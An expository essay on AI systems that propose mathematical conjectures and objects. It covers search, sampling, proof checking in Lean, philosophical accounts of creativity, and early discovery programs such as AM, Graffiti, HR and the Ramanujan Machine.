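# Original conjectures and mathematical objects from AI, and how to tell creativity from high-throughput generation

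## Conjectures, constructions and the systems that propose them

A conjecture is a mathematical statement proposed as true without a proof. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, describe mathematical research as a loop in which people spot a pattern, state it as a conjecture, and look for a proof and for an example that refutes it. For most of the history of computing, people made the conjectures and machines helped with the calculations. AI systems now propose conjectures too, and find examples that refute them. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, the study of arrangements of points, lines and other simple shapes. *OEIS Open* (2026), a paper on how many conjectures language models can turn into theorems, cites that result and ten further advances that OpenAI published on 1 August.

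The originality of such results depends partly on how a system arrived at them. A small example from arithmetic introduces the terms.

### A conjecture that fails at the forty-first case

The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. Leonhard Euler pointed out in a letter in the 1770s that the first 40 values are prime, and *Euler's prime-producing polynomial revisited* (Heffernan, Lord and MacHale, 2024) lists them, from 41 to 1601. Someone who checked only those values might well conjecture, wrongly, that the formula gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards.

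The number 40 is a counterexample, an object that shows a general statement to be false. An object here is anything that a person can exhibit and check, such as a number, a formula, an algorithm, a set of points in the plane, or a graph (a set of points with lines joining some of them).

One counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture, since the conjecture covers every n. Confirming cases cannot prove it, because even after 40 billion of them, infinitely many values of n remain untested. A long run of confirmations can also mislead. MathWorld's entry *Prime-Generating Polynomial* includes the formula n⁶ + 1091, which gives no primes for n = 1 through 3,905 but gives one at n = 3,906.

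The same asymmetry holds for deep problems such as the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere also agrees with that sphere on what counts as a smooth curve or function. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that one space that breaks this rule would disprove the conjecture. OpenAI announced such a space in six papers dated 4 December 2026, and according to a separate build report, a computer proof checker accepted the central theorem.

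A mathematician needs a proof to establish a statement about infinitely many cases. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls David Hilbert's definition, from about a century ago, of a proof as a finite sequence of formal statements. Each statement is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B".

Proofs in practice are much less formal, and some take only one line of algebra. Substituting n = 41k into Euler's formula, where k is any positive whole number, gives 41 × (41k² + k + 1), which is a multiple of 41 and larger than 41, so it cannot be prime. This is a construction, a recipe that produces an object or a family of objects. It yields infinitely many counterexamples, at n = 41, 82, 123 and so on.

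Weinmann, in *Euler's prime-generating polynomial refresher*, gives a more general argument that refutes every conjecture of this type. If f is a non-constant polynomial with whole-number coefficients and f(m) has absolute value greater than 1, then f(m) divides f(m + k·f(m)) for every whole number k. When k is large enough, f(m + k·f(m)) is larger than f(m) in absolute value, so it is not prime. Hence no such polynomial is prime at every whole number, a theorem that MathWorld credits to Christian Goldbach. The recipe n = 41k is the case m = 0, where f(m) = 41.

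Patterns among the failures can lead to theorems too. The first few values of n at which Euler's formula gives a composite (non-prime) number are 40, 41, 44, 49, 56, 65 and 76, and each exceeds 40 by a perfect square. The first four of these composite numbers factorise as 41 × 41, 41 × 43, 43 × 47 and 47 × 53, and each after the first is a product of two neighbouring values of the formula. If f(n) = n² + n + 41, the natural guess is that f(40 + k²) = f(k − 1) × f(k), and a few lines of algebra prove it.

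Other conjectures about the same formula remain open, including that it gives infinitely many primes. Heffernan and colleagues also conjecture that no value is a fifth, seventh or higher odd power of a whole number. Their evidence is a computer search over powers 5, 7, 9 and 11 and all n up to a million, which found no counterexample. Modest conjectures often begin this way, with a definite statement and some failed attempts to disprove it.

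### Search

Search means going through candidates by a rule until one passes a test. To refute the conjecture that n² + n + 41 is always prime, a program can try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it reaches the first counterexample, n = 40. *Mathematics and Machine Creativity* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls search algorithms the backbone of traditional AI. Breadth-first search looks at every option at one stage before moving to the next, while depth-first search follows one line of choices to its end and then backs up.

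Both become infeasible when there are too many candidates. A graph on 20 points has 190 possible lines, and since each can be present or absent, there are more than 10⁵⁷ graphs. Programmers therefore add heuristics, which are rules of thumb for trying promising candidates first, and pruning, which discards whole groups of candidates at once. In one approach that Chen and Jiang describe, the program adds or removes lines in a graph and receives a reward based on how badly the graph violates the conjecture it is trying to disprove.

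Search remains productive, and AI sometimes helps write the search program. In November 2026 Kaloeidas and Georgiadis reported a degree-four polynomial whose first 50 values, ignoring minus signs, are all different primes. The best earlier degree-four polynomial in MathWorld's list gives 49. According to MathWorld, Anthropic's model Claude assisted with the search program.

### Generative models and sampling

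A generative model is a trained system that outputs new items resembling its training data, one draw at a time. The most familiar kind is the large language model, which produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Large Language Models* (2026) defines the token at position m as a random draw from this probability distribution, which depends on tokens 1 to m − 1. The program appends the drawn token and repeats the process.

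Sampling means drawing at random according to the model's probabilities. To sample a candidate, a system runs the process to its end once and takes the finished formula, graph or program as one proposal. A second run from the same starting text will usually give a different proposal. A system's proposal distribution is the set of probabilities with which it proposes each possible candidate. A graph with a probability of one in a thousand will turn up about once in every thousand draws.

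A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At T = 2 the probabilities become about 70%, 22% and 7%, so the rarest token is about seven times as likely as before. At T = 0.5 they become about 99%, 1% and 0.01%. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that as T approaches zero, the procedure approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Raising the temperature produces more unusual candidates and more nonsense, without changing the trained model.

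### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through many intermediate steps before it answers. It still produces text by sampling, but within one answer it can test a guess on small cases, find a contradiction, drop the guess and try another. In their survey, last revised in March 2025, Liang and colleagues judged that language models still fell short on long, intricate reasoning. That judgement is now out of date. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman reports in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 articles with new results across many branches of mathematics, and that, according to the company, its models worked for an average of three hours on each.

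A reasoning model can discard many ideas in three hours of work before it gives one answer. That answer may look like a single sample but result from a long search, which makes generating harder to distinguish from searching.

### Verifiers and the proof checker Lean

A verifier is a program or procedure that checks or scores a candidate without relying on the person or system that proposed it. For the candidate n = 40, a simple verifier can compute 1681 and divide it by 2, 3, 5 and so on until it finds that 41 divides it exactly. Some verifiers return yes or no, and others return a score, such as the number of primes in a run, which a system can then try to improve.

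Conjectures are harder to check than objects, because testing can refute a conjecture but cannot confirm it. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers prompted three language models for conjectures in algebra and then searched for counterexamples by computer. The search refuted all but 40 of the distinct conjectures (9.52%), and those 40 could still be false. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that even when the search for counterexamples is automated, people still have to judge whether a machine's conjectures are new and interesting.

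When the claim covers infinitely many cases, the verifier has to check a proof. Most mathematicians use Lean for this, a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. A person or an AI system writes both the statement and its proof in Lean's language. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Lean converts the proof into an explicit object in its underlying logic, and a small program called the kernel then checks that object. A mistake in the much larger software around the kernel therefore cannot make an invalid proof pass.

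More than 700 people have contributed to mathlib, Lean's shared library. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts it at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Translating a proof for a checker used to be slow, and the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. AI systems now do this translation, and in September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its system had written in 11 days.

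Even when a proof has been checked, the reader still has to confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, shows how easily a formal statement can be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A Lean version that lets a, b and c be any "natural numbers" looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

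Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with accompanying Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One safeguard is Comparator, a tool on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages. It takes the theorem statement from a file the sceptical reader controls and the proof from a file the other party supplies.

### Whether a system that generates and filters has had an idea

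All of these verifiers check the candidate, but not how the system found it. A search program can refute the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime by trying n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it reaches 40. Someone else could write n² + n as n × (n + 1) and notice that n = 40 gives 40 × 41 + 41 = 41 × 41. The verifier accepts 40 in both cases. But the second method also refutes the same claim about n² + n + c for every whole number c greater than 1, because n = c − 1 always gives c². The search program would have to start again for each c.

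It is harder to see how a generative model reached its answer. A language model may answer "40" because it used the factorisation, because Euler's polynomial appeared many times in its training data, or because one of hundreds of samples happened to give that number, and the answer looks the same in each case.

Views differ on whether a system has had an idea when it produces many candidates and a checker keeps the good ones. One view is that a system designed to generate has a real advantage over search, because it has learned to propose new objects that no hand-written rule would reach. The opposing view is that its outputs are shallow patterns without abstraction, and that the good results come from volume and the checker. Both views have roots in the same passage of Liang and colleagues, who call generative AI "by definition, designed for generation" and attribute its creativity to fast,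 plentiful output guided by "relatively shallow pattern recognition".

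## What creativity requires beyond producing something new

Whether a system that generates and filters has had a creative idea depends on what counts as creative, and researchers disagree about that. The survey *Creativity in AI* (2024) cites a list from the year 2000 of more than 100 proposed definitions. Nearly everyone agrees that something must be new to be creative, but they disagree about whether it must also be valuable and whether it matters how its maker arrived at it.

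### Original and effective

The psychologists Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out the most common definition of creativity in *The Standard Definition of Creativity* (2012). Something is creative if it is original and effective, where "effective" means valuable for the task at hand. Novelty alone is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives the example of a meaningless string of letters, which can easily be new without being creative.

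In mathematics, a checker can settle part of the question of effectiveness by verifying that a statement is true or that an object has the required property. For this reason, *ALPS* (Xie, Ye and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark for language models, applies the two criteria to mathematical constructions. But passing the check doesn't make a statement valuable, and even a failed attempt can turn out to be useful. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Percy Heawood found an error in it in 1890, but the first successful proof, in 1976, grew out of Kempe's method.

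Some philosophers would drop the value requirement because of cases like this. The encyclopedia summarises an example from Alison Hills and Alexander Bird, who imagine a new torture device so badly designed that it kills its victims at once. It fails as a method of torture, but Hills and Bird would still call it creative. Dropping the value requirement is awkward for mathematics, though, because it leaves no way to tell a new idea from the millions of new but pointless true statements a computer can print.

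### New to whom, and in what way

The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, adds a third requirement, holding that creative ideas are new, surprising and valuable. She also separates two meanings of "new". An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody had it before. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and coming second did not make either of them less creative. Likewise, someone who worked out unaided that Euler's formula gives a composite number at 40 plus any perfect square would be P-creative, even if someone else had noticed it earlier.

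The personal sense of "new" is hard to apply to a language model. A formula that surprises the user may have been in the model's training data, in which case it was in effect not new to the model. The encyclopedia also reports the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner's view that a creative idea must be original, meaning not copied. Applying that to a model requires searching its training data for rewordings and close variants as well as exact copies.

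Boden distinguishes three ways of producing new ideas:

- Combination puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists compared the atom to the solar system.
- Exploration finds something new within an existing "conceptual space", a style of thinking with its own rules. People have long since played every possible game of noughts and crosses, but chess still has room for new moves.
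- Transformation changes the rules of the space, so that ideas become possible that were impossible before. The encyclopedia's mathematical example is Nikolai Lobachevsky, who dropped Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and arrived at a different geometry.

In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), Boden judged combining ideas the hardest kind of creativity for AI, partly because no program had the store of concepts that an adult builds up over a lifetime. Language models have since acquired a very large store. Boden grants that a computer could produce new combinations for ever, but most would be of no interest because nothing links the two ideas. The dispute about throughput now concerns this other difficulty, which Boden describes as generating and pruning combinations so that many of them are valuable.

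The line between exploring and transforming is also blurred. Boden concedes that any rule change, however trivial, makes some new structures possible, so a person has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental.

### Machine creativity as fast, pattern-guided output

Liang and colleagues say human creativity involves recognising complex patterns, abstracting concepts and forming mental models of the world. They define machine creativity as "high-throughput generation of outputs guided by relatively shallow pattern recognition".

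The definition describes how a certain kind of system works, and any system that works that way qualifies. Unlike Boden's definition and the standard one, it places no condition on the output, not even that it be new or valuable.

The definition also assumes too much about machines. If a machine formed a general concept and used it on new cases, its work would fit the description of human creativity better than that of machine creativity. Whether any machine does this has to be settled with evidence rather than by definition. Liang and colleagues also give no scale for "shallow", so two people could disagree about whether the definition applies to the same output.

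### Judging the product or the process

Accounts of creativity also differ on whether it matters how a product came about. On a product-first account, only the result matters. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) cites the psychologist Teresa Amabile as a leading defender of this view, which holds that judges should not need to know where a product came from. On a process-first account, the result must also have come about in the right way. The standard example, from the philosopher Berys Gaut, is a studio visitor who knocks over some paints, which happen to spill into a beautiful and original picture. Most people would not call the visitor creative.

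Many philosophers conclude that creativity requires intentional agency, meaning that the maker acts on conscious goals. Runco moved some way towards this view in 2023, eleven years after the article with Jaeger. Runco granted that AI output can be original and effective, but called it "artificial creativity" because it lacks the authenticity and intentionality of human work. So one of the two authors most closely associated with the standard definition no longer considers it enough to distinguish human work from AI output.

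Pearson and colleagues argue that creativity does not require intention. They note that some experts call AI creative while denying that it has conscious goals, and that human artists often work without a clear idea of what they are making. They suggest treating creativity as an ability. The maker must be organised so that it has produced something new and valuable, and could do so again, by a process that is not merely random. They would call a sealed box that kept producing masterpieces creative on its record alone, even if it could not explain how it made them. A box that broke down after one masterpiece would not qualify, and neither would a monkey typing at random.

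Their argument relies partly on counts showing that the phrase "creative AI" has become more common in books and news. This is weak support because, as they acknowledge, the phrase can also name a field or appear in a denial that AI is creative. The case of the sealed box does not depend on these counts.

For mathematics, the philosopher Eamon Duede, in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, lists methods that philosophers generally agree are not creative: guessing, pure luck, random processes and brute force, which means mechanically checking every possibility. Duede illustrates this with the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Carl Friedrich Gauss paired 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, giving 50 pairs that each add up to 101, for a total of 5,050. A one-line program gets the same answer by adding the numbers in order, without using any structure in the problem.

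Duede then compares two uses of computers in research. In the first, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 by using mathematical argument to reduce infinitely many maps to a finite list of configurations, which a computer then checked. Duede counts this as "disciplinary creativity", the creative use of a field's own expertise on a problem that its experts value.

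The other case is a search for large cap sets, which are sets of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. A language model wrote short programs, a scoring program measured the cap sets they built, and the best programs went back to the model as examples, for about a million rounds. In eight dimensions the system found a cap set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. Duede is willing to call the approach creative in some general sense, but denies that mathematical creativity produced the result, because the scoring program was the only part of the system designed around cap sets.

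This argument is weaker for newer systems. The model in the cap-set work specialised in computer code, but a reasoning model trained extensively on mathematics may use techniques from the field itself. Duede's reason for the verdict would then no longer apply.

### Generating and selecting in human thought

Duede's list of uncreative methods also creates a problem for human mathematicians. The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that the unconscious mind runs mechanically through combinations of ideas, some of which reach conscious attention. Quantity also seems to matter in people's conscious work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Dean Simonton found that creators tended to do their best work in the periods when they produced the most. The chemist Linus Pauling advised having many ideas and learning which to throw away.

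If Poincaré was right, people also generate combinations at random and then select among them, so working this way does not by itself show that a process is uncreative. People and programs could still differ in the quality of their proposals and selection. A mathematician who considers thirty combinations and a program that considers thirty million may reach the same formula.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined a creative solution as one that uses a concept absent from the statement of the problem. *Mathematics and Creative AI* adopts this definition, which doesn't depend on the mind of the solver. The usual example is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover an 8-by-8 grid with two diagonally opposite corners missing. Colour isn't part of the problem, but colouring the grid like a chessboard shows that they can't. The missing corners have the same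 colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. Since each domino covers one square of each colour, 31 dominoes would need 31 of each.

The problem does not mention colour. Anyone can apply McCarthy's test by comparing the written solution with the problem, so it is more practical than asking about intentions. However, the test cannot show whether the solver invented the colouring or remembered it, and the argument is now so famous that a language model could easily have remembered it.

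### Four hard cases

Four examples from mathematics bring out where these accounts disagree.

| | Original and effective | New, surprising and valuable | Fast output guided by shallow patterns | Reached by a creative method | Repeatable ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random true equations | No | No | Only if a trained model writes them | No | No |
| The 1966 counterexample to Euler | Yes | Yes, by exploration | No | No | Doubtful |
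| Ramanujan's formulas | Yes | Yes, mostly by exploration | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Galois's groups | Yes, in hindsight | Yes, by transformation | No | Yes | Yes |

**Random true equations.** A program picks two thirty-digit numbers at random and prints an equation giving their sum. There are so many possible pairs that the equation is almost certainly new, and it is true. But it is worthless, so it fails both the standard definition of creativity and Boden's. If a small model trained on pages of arithmetic generates the equations instead, in the style of those pages, the output is no better. But it comes quickly and follows shallow patterns, so the program now meets Liang and colleagues' definition of machine creativity.

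**The 1966 counterexample.** Euler conjectured in 1769 that at least n nth powers are needed to add up to another nth power, for every n above 2. For fifth powers, that means at least five of them. Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on sums of like powers*, reported that a direct search on a CDC 6600 computer had found a sum with only four:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

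Both sides equal 61,917,364,224. The whole paper is two sentences long.

The accounts disagree most sharply about this case. The equation was new and refuted a conjecture almost two hundred years old, so it ranks high on a product account. On Duede's list, a direct search is brute force and therefore uncreative. Requiring intention does not resolve the conflict, because Lander and Parkin set up their search on purpose, unlike someone who spills paint. One could credit them with deciding to search, but the computer found the equation.

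On the ability account, the answer depends on what else the search could find. Multiplying all five numbers by 2 or 3 gives further solutions without any more searching. Despite 38 years of improvements in computers, no one found an essentially different solution in positive whole numbers until 2004, when Jim Frye found 55⁵ + 3183⁵ + 28969⁵ + 85282⁵ = 85359⁵.

**Ramanujan's formulas.** In January 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras with little formal training, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy a letter containing about a hundred formulas, almost all without proof. One of them was

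1 − 5(1/2)³ + 9((1 × 3)/(2 × 4))³ − 13((1 × 3 × 5)/(2 × 4 × 6))³ + … = 2/π

Gustav Bauer had published it in 1859. If Ramanujan found it independently, as seems likely, it was P-creative without being H-creative.

A formula can be useful before anyone has proved it, so an account that judges creativity by its products cannot simply equate value with proof. Ramanujan's 1914 series for 1/π is an example. Its first term alone gives π as 9801/(2206√2), which is correct to six decimal places. William Gosper used the series in 1985 to compute some 17 million digits of π, and Jonathan and Peter Borwein published a full proof in 1987.

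A process account is hard to apply when evidence of the process is missing. Ramanujan worked on a slate, wiped it clean and copied mainly the results into notebooks, so little remains to show whether he derived a given formula or made an inspired guess. If it was a guess, Duede's list would exclude it. The ability account handles this case best, because the notebooks contain more than 3,000 results, nearly all of them correct, and that record rules out luck even though his method is unknown.

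**Galois's groups.** Sixteenth-century mathematicians had formulas for solving equations up to the fourth degree using only arithmetic and roots. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula covers every equation of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois asked which individual equations have solutions of this kind. For each equation, he considered the rearrangements of its solutions that keep every algebraic relation between them true. These rearrangements form what mathematicians now call a group, because doing two in a row gives another of them and each can be undone.

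The equation x² − 2 = 0, for example, has the solutions √2 and −√2, and its group has two members, one that swaps them and one that leaves them in place. Galois showed that an equation can be solved using arithmetic and roots exactly when its group breaks down into simple steps of a certain type.

This is creative by all the accounts of human creativity in the table, and it also passes McCarthy's test, because the question about formulas does not mention rearrangements. But the verdict can depend on when it is made. Siméon Denis Poisson, reviewing the work for the Paris Academy in 1831, found it too unclear to approve, so a judge applying "original and effective" then could reasonably have said no. Galois died the next year at 20, and Joseph Liouville published the papers only in 1846. The change was also less abrupt than it looks, since Joseph-Louis Lagrange had studied rearrangements of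 solutions around 1770.

The accounts often disagree because some assess the object, some the method that led to it, and some the maker's record. Boden recommends asking how creative an idea is, and in which ways, instead of whether it is creative.

### Measuring creativity against throughput

Four features are open to measurement, and they do not require a view about consciousness or intentions.

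Searching the literature tests whether an idea is historically new. Hardy in effect did this when he sorted known formulas from unknown ones in Ramanujan's letter. Searching a model's training data tests whether the idea is new to the model. Random equations pass both tests, so creativity requires at least one feature besides novelty.

Value is harder to score. A verifier can confirm the fifth-power equation in a moment, but the equation matters because it refuted a conjecture. Evidence of value includes whether people had already asked the question and whether they later use the answer. Galois's case shows that such evidence can take decades to arrive.

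Economy of attempts is the number of candidates a system tries per success, including unpublished ones. Suppose one system succeeds once in 10 attempts on average and another once in 10,000. If the first makes 50 attempts and the second 50,000, each has more than a 99% chance of at least one success. Their published results could look identical, even though the first system's candidates succeed a thousand times as often.

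The number of possible candidates also distinguishes two refutations of Euler's conjecture. One used four numbers below 144, which can be chosen in about 18 million ways, so a fast computer can try them all. Noam Elkies refuted the conjecture for fourth powers in the 1980s with the equation 2682440⁴ + 15365639⁴ + 18796760⁴ = 20615673⁴. Trying every set of three numbers below 20615673 would take more than 10²¹ attempts. Elkies instead used the theory of elliptic curves, a type of equation whose known solutions can be used to find more.

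Attempts are easier to study in machines than in people, because a laboratory can log every attempt a machine makes, while nobody can count the combinations that passed through Poincaré's unconscious. The log has to include the ideas that a reasoning model drops before it answers, or the count will be too low and the model will look better than it is.

An idea transfers when it can be used on other problems. Elkies's method gives infinitely many counterexamples, whereas the 1966 equation gives only its own multiples. Groups have gone much further, from equations to geometry, crystals and particle physics. But a test has to distinguish an idea that transfers from a procedure that is merely general. Duede points out that the cap-set system also works on quite different problems. Brute force does too, even though it starts from nothing on each new problem. A fairer test would give a system a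 second, related problem with and without access to its solution of the first, and compare the number of attempts it needs.

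## When a conjecture is worth having

Conjectures, like random true equations, are easy to produce in bulk. Researchers learned this decades before language models could do mathematics, when they wrote programs to generate conjectures and found that the hard part was deciding which ones to keep.

### AM and its agenda

Douglas Lenat wrote the program AM for a doctoral thesis at Stanford (Lenat, 1976). It was meant to model how mathematicians arrive at new concepts and at plausible statements connecting them, but not how they prove those statements. AM started with 115 simple concepts, such as sets, equality and union. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots for its definition, examples, generalisations, worth and so on, most of them blank. About 250 heuristics guided the program in filling the blanks and proposed further tasks, which went onto an agenda ranked by the strength of the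 reasons for each task. AM repeatedly carried out the top task.

AM reached the prime numbers by following heuristics. Few pairs of sets turned out to be equal, so it used a heuristic for weakening the equality test. One weaker test is whether two sets have the same length, and this led to whole numbers. Later AM arrived at multiplication, and from there it reached the divisors of a number by using a heuristic for inverting interesting functions. Another heuristic was to look at the cases where a function gives extreme results. This led to the numbers with very few divisors, which are the primes.

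The same heuristic leads to the opposite extreme, numbers with more divisors than any smaller number: 1, 2, 4, 6, 12, 24, 36 and so on. Lenat thought studying them was a waste of time compared with studying the primes, but they turned out to follow a regular pattern. Ramanujan had published the same definition in 1915.

Lenat's *Evaluating AM* (1978) reports that about 130 of AM's roughly 200 new concepts were reasonable things to explore, and about two dozen of those were significant. Lenat called the other sixty or seventy "real losers". One of them tests whether two things are equal and then inserts the answer, "true" or "false", into a set.

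Lenat also varied how AM chose its tasks. When AM picked at random from the top 20 tasks on the agenda, major discoveries took about three times as much computing time. In a more extreme experiment, Lenat kept every proposed task, however weak, gave all the starting concepts the same worth and let AM pick at random from the whole list. New concepts then appeared faster than before, but most were poor, and progress slowed by a factor of at least a hundred.

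Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected that AM's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. Some published rules relied on undefined phrases such as "structurally similar". Another rule raised the priority of anything the user had recently mentioned, so the user could have supplied some of the guidance. Lenat conceded that his thesis was sloppy in places and that the code contained about 150 rules, some of them very large, rather than the 243 listed in the thesis. But he maintained that the thesis described the control structure correctly and that the reported discoveries came from runs without any human guidance.

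Lenat's own explanation of AM's success also changed. In *EURISKO*, a 1983 paper on AM's successor, he wrote that AM worked by making small changes to short programs in the language Lisp, which happens to suit mathematics. For example, a Lisp program can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items and then doing the same with the rest. Removing the comparison of items turns it into a test of whether the lists have the same length. But small changes to the heuristics themselves almost always gave useless rules.

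In generative-model terms, Lisp gave AM a good proposal distribution. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, also asked "where the meaning really resides" in such concepts. They granted that any system that writes enough short Lisp programs will produce some that an observer can read as sophisticated mathematics. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody ran the follow-up studies that could have separated these explanations.

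### Graffiti and the Dalmatian rule

Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote the program Graffiti at the University of Houston in the mid-1980s. It stores a collection of graphs and calculates several numerical properties of each. It then proposes inequalities between these properties and discards any that fail for a stored graph. Far too many survive, because weakening a true inequality produces another true one. In the 1990s Fajtlowicz added the Dalmatian rule, which keeps a surviving inequality only if it gives a better bound than all earlier ones for at least one stored graph.

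Suppose the program is looking for lower bounds on a graph's independence number, the size of the largest set of points with no line between any two of them. The collection has three graphs: a path on three points, a ring of five points, and four points with a line between every pair. The only bound so far is that the independence number is at least 1.

The candidate conjecture is that the independence number is at least the radius. Each point has a distance, counted in lines, to the point farthest from it. The radius is the smallest of these distances, and the diameter is the largest.

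| | Path on 3 points | Ring of 5 points | Complete graph on 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence number | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Earlier bound | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Radius | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Points ÷ (most lines at any point + 1) | 1 | 1.67 | 1 |
| Diameter | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The radius never exceeds the independence number, and on the ring it improves the bound from 1 to 2, so the program keeps it. The program drops "at least the radius minus 1" because that bound, though also true, improves nothing. The radius bound holds for every connected graph, because a connected graph of radius r always contains a path of 2r − 1 points with no lines between them except those along the path. Every second point, starting from the first, gives r points with no lines between them.

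The other two rows of the table show how much the results depend on the stored graphs. Dividing the number of points by one more than the largest number of lines at any point gives a bound that is true for all graphs. On the stored graphs it never exceeds the radius, so the program discards it. The program would have kept it if the collection had included the Petersen graph, which has ten points with three lines at each, because there the formula gives 2.5 and the radius is 2.

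The diameter passes both parts of the rule and equals the independence number on all three graphs, so no later bound can improve on it there. But the bound is false in general, since a path on four points has diameter 3 and independence number 2. Once someone adds that path to the collection, the program drops the diameter and can resume improving its bounds.

### HR and the Ramanujan Machine

Simon Colton's program HR, named after Hardy and Ramanujan, builds concepts with a small set of production rules, each of which turns one or two old concepts into a new one. For example, it might start from the divisors of each number. The "size" rule counts them, and the "split" rule fixes the count at two, which gives the primes. The "negate" rule then gives the non-primes. The "compose" rule combines two concepts, and can produce the numbers whose count of divisors is one of their divisors (1, 2,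 8, 9, 12, 18, 24 and so on).

HR makes conjectures by comparing lists of examples. If two lists agree, it conjectures that the concepts are equivalent, and if one list lies inside another, it conjectures that the first concept implies the second. The odd numbers in the last list begin 1, 9, 225, 441, 625, which are all perfect squares. The conjecture that every odd number in the list is a perfect square is true and easy to prove. Each number in the list is divisible by its count of divisors. An odd number has only odd divisors, so that count must be odd, and only perfect squares have an odd count. The concept had seemed new, but Curtis Cooper and Robert Kennedy had studied the same numbers in 1990.

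The Ramanujan Machine, from the Technion in Israel, looks for formulas for constants such as e and π. It compares two long lists. One contains simple expressions in the constant, and the other contains continued fractions, in which each denominator contains a further fraction. The program calculates both lists to a few digits, looks for matches, and recalculates the matches to many more digits. One of its results is

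e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − 4/(8 − …))))

Cutting the fraction off after one, two, three and four terms gives 4, 3.8, 3.7857 and 3.7845, and the left side is about 3.7844.

Checking more digits is an effective way to filter out coincidences. Suppose the lists hold a million expressions and a billion fractions, or 10¹⁵ pairs. If two unrelated numbers agree to ten digits about once in 10¹⁰ cases, about 100,000 pairs will match by accident. At 50 digits, the expected number of accidental matches is 10⁻³⁵. Such a match is still not a proof, although mathematicians have since proved this formula and several others. Extra digits also don't make a formula important. George Andrews, an expert on Ramanujan's mathematics, found some of the results amazing but not of Ramanujan's calibre.

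### Five criteria of worth

Mathematicians want a conjecture to be true, but a false one can be worth refuting, as Euler's conjecture on sums of powers was. Computers are good at rejecting false statements that have small counterexamples, and all the programs described here do this with stored examples or numerical checks.

A conjecture should also be non-trivial, meaning it does not follow immediately from known results. "At least the radius minus 1" fails this test, and the conjecture about odd numbers and squares barely passes. The Dalmatian rule removes statements that are weaker than others on the list, but it does not filter out a strong statement with a two-line proof.

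Novelty here means historical novelty. AM and HR both produced concepts that were new to the program but already in print.

How interesting a conjecture is can be harder to judge, because it depends on which questions a field cares about. AM's worth numbers were an early attempt to score interest. In *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) report that most AI conjectures are trivial, already known or false. They attribute the weak judgement of current systems to their limited access to the context that makes a question timely.

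A conjecture is fruitful if it leads to further work. Graffiti has the best record among the early programs, with about 80 publications on its conjectures. In 1988 Fan Chung proved one of these conjectures, that the average distance between points in a connected graph is at most the graph's independence number. Nobody could have predicted that record from the conjectures when the program printed them.

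### The Birch test

The best-known attempt to turn such criteria into a test takes its name from Bryan Birch. In the early 1960s Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used a computer in Cambridge to count the solutions of elliptic curves modulo primes, and found a pattern that became one of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. At a Cambridge programme in 2023, after watching a recorded lecture by Birch, the participants proposed a benchmark for discoveries by AI, as recounted by He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*. It has three conditions:

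- **Automatic.** The AI must make the discovery without human intervention. The survey *Mathematics* (2025) spells out that people may not choose the data, the literature or the algorithm.
- **Interpretable.** The result must be a precise statement that means something to a mathematician. A neural network that predicts a quantity accurately without yielding a statement fails.
- **Non-trivial.** The conjecture must be hard and interesting enough for experts to work on it.

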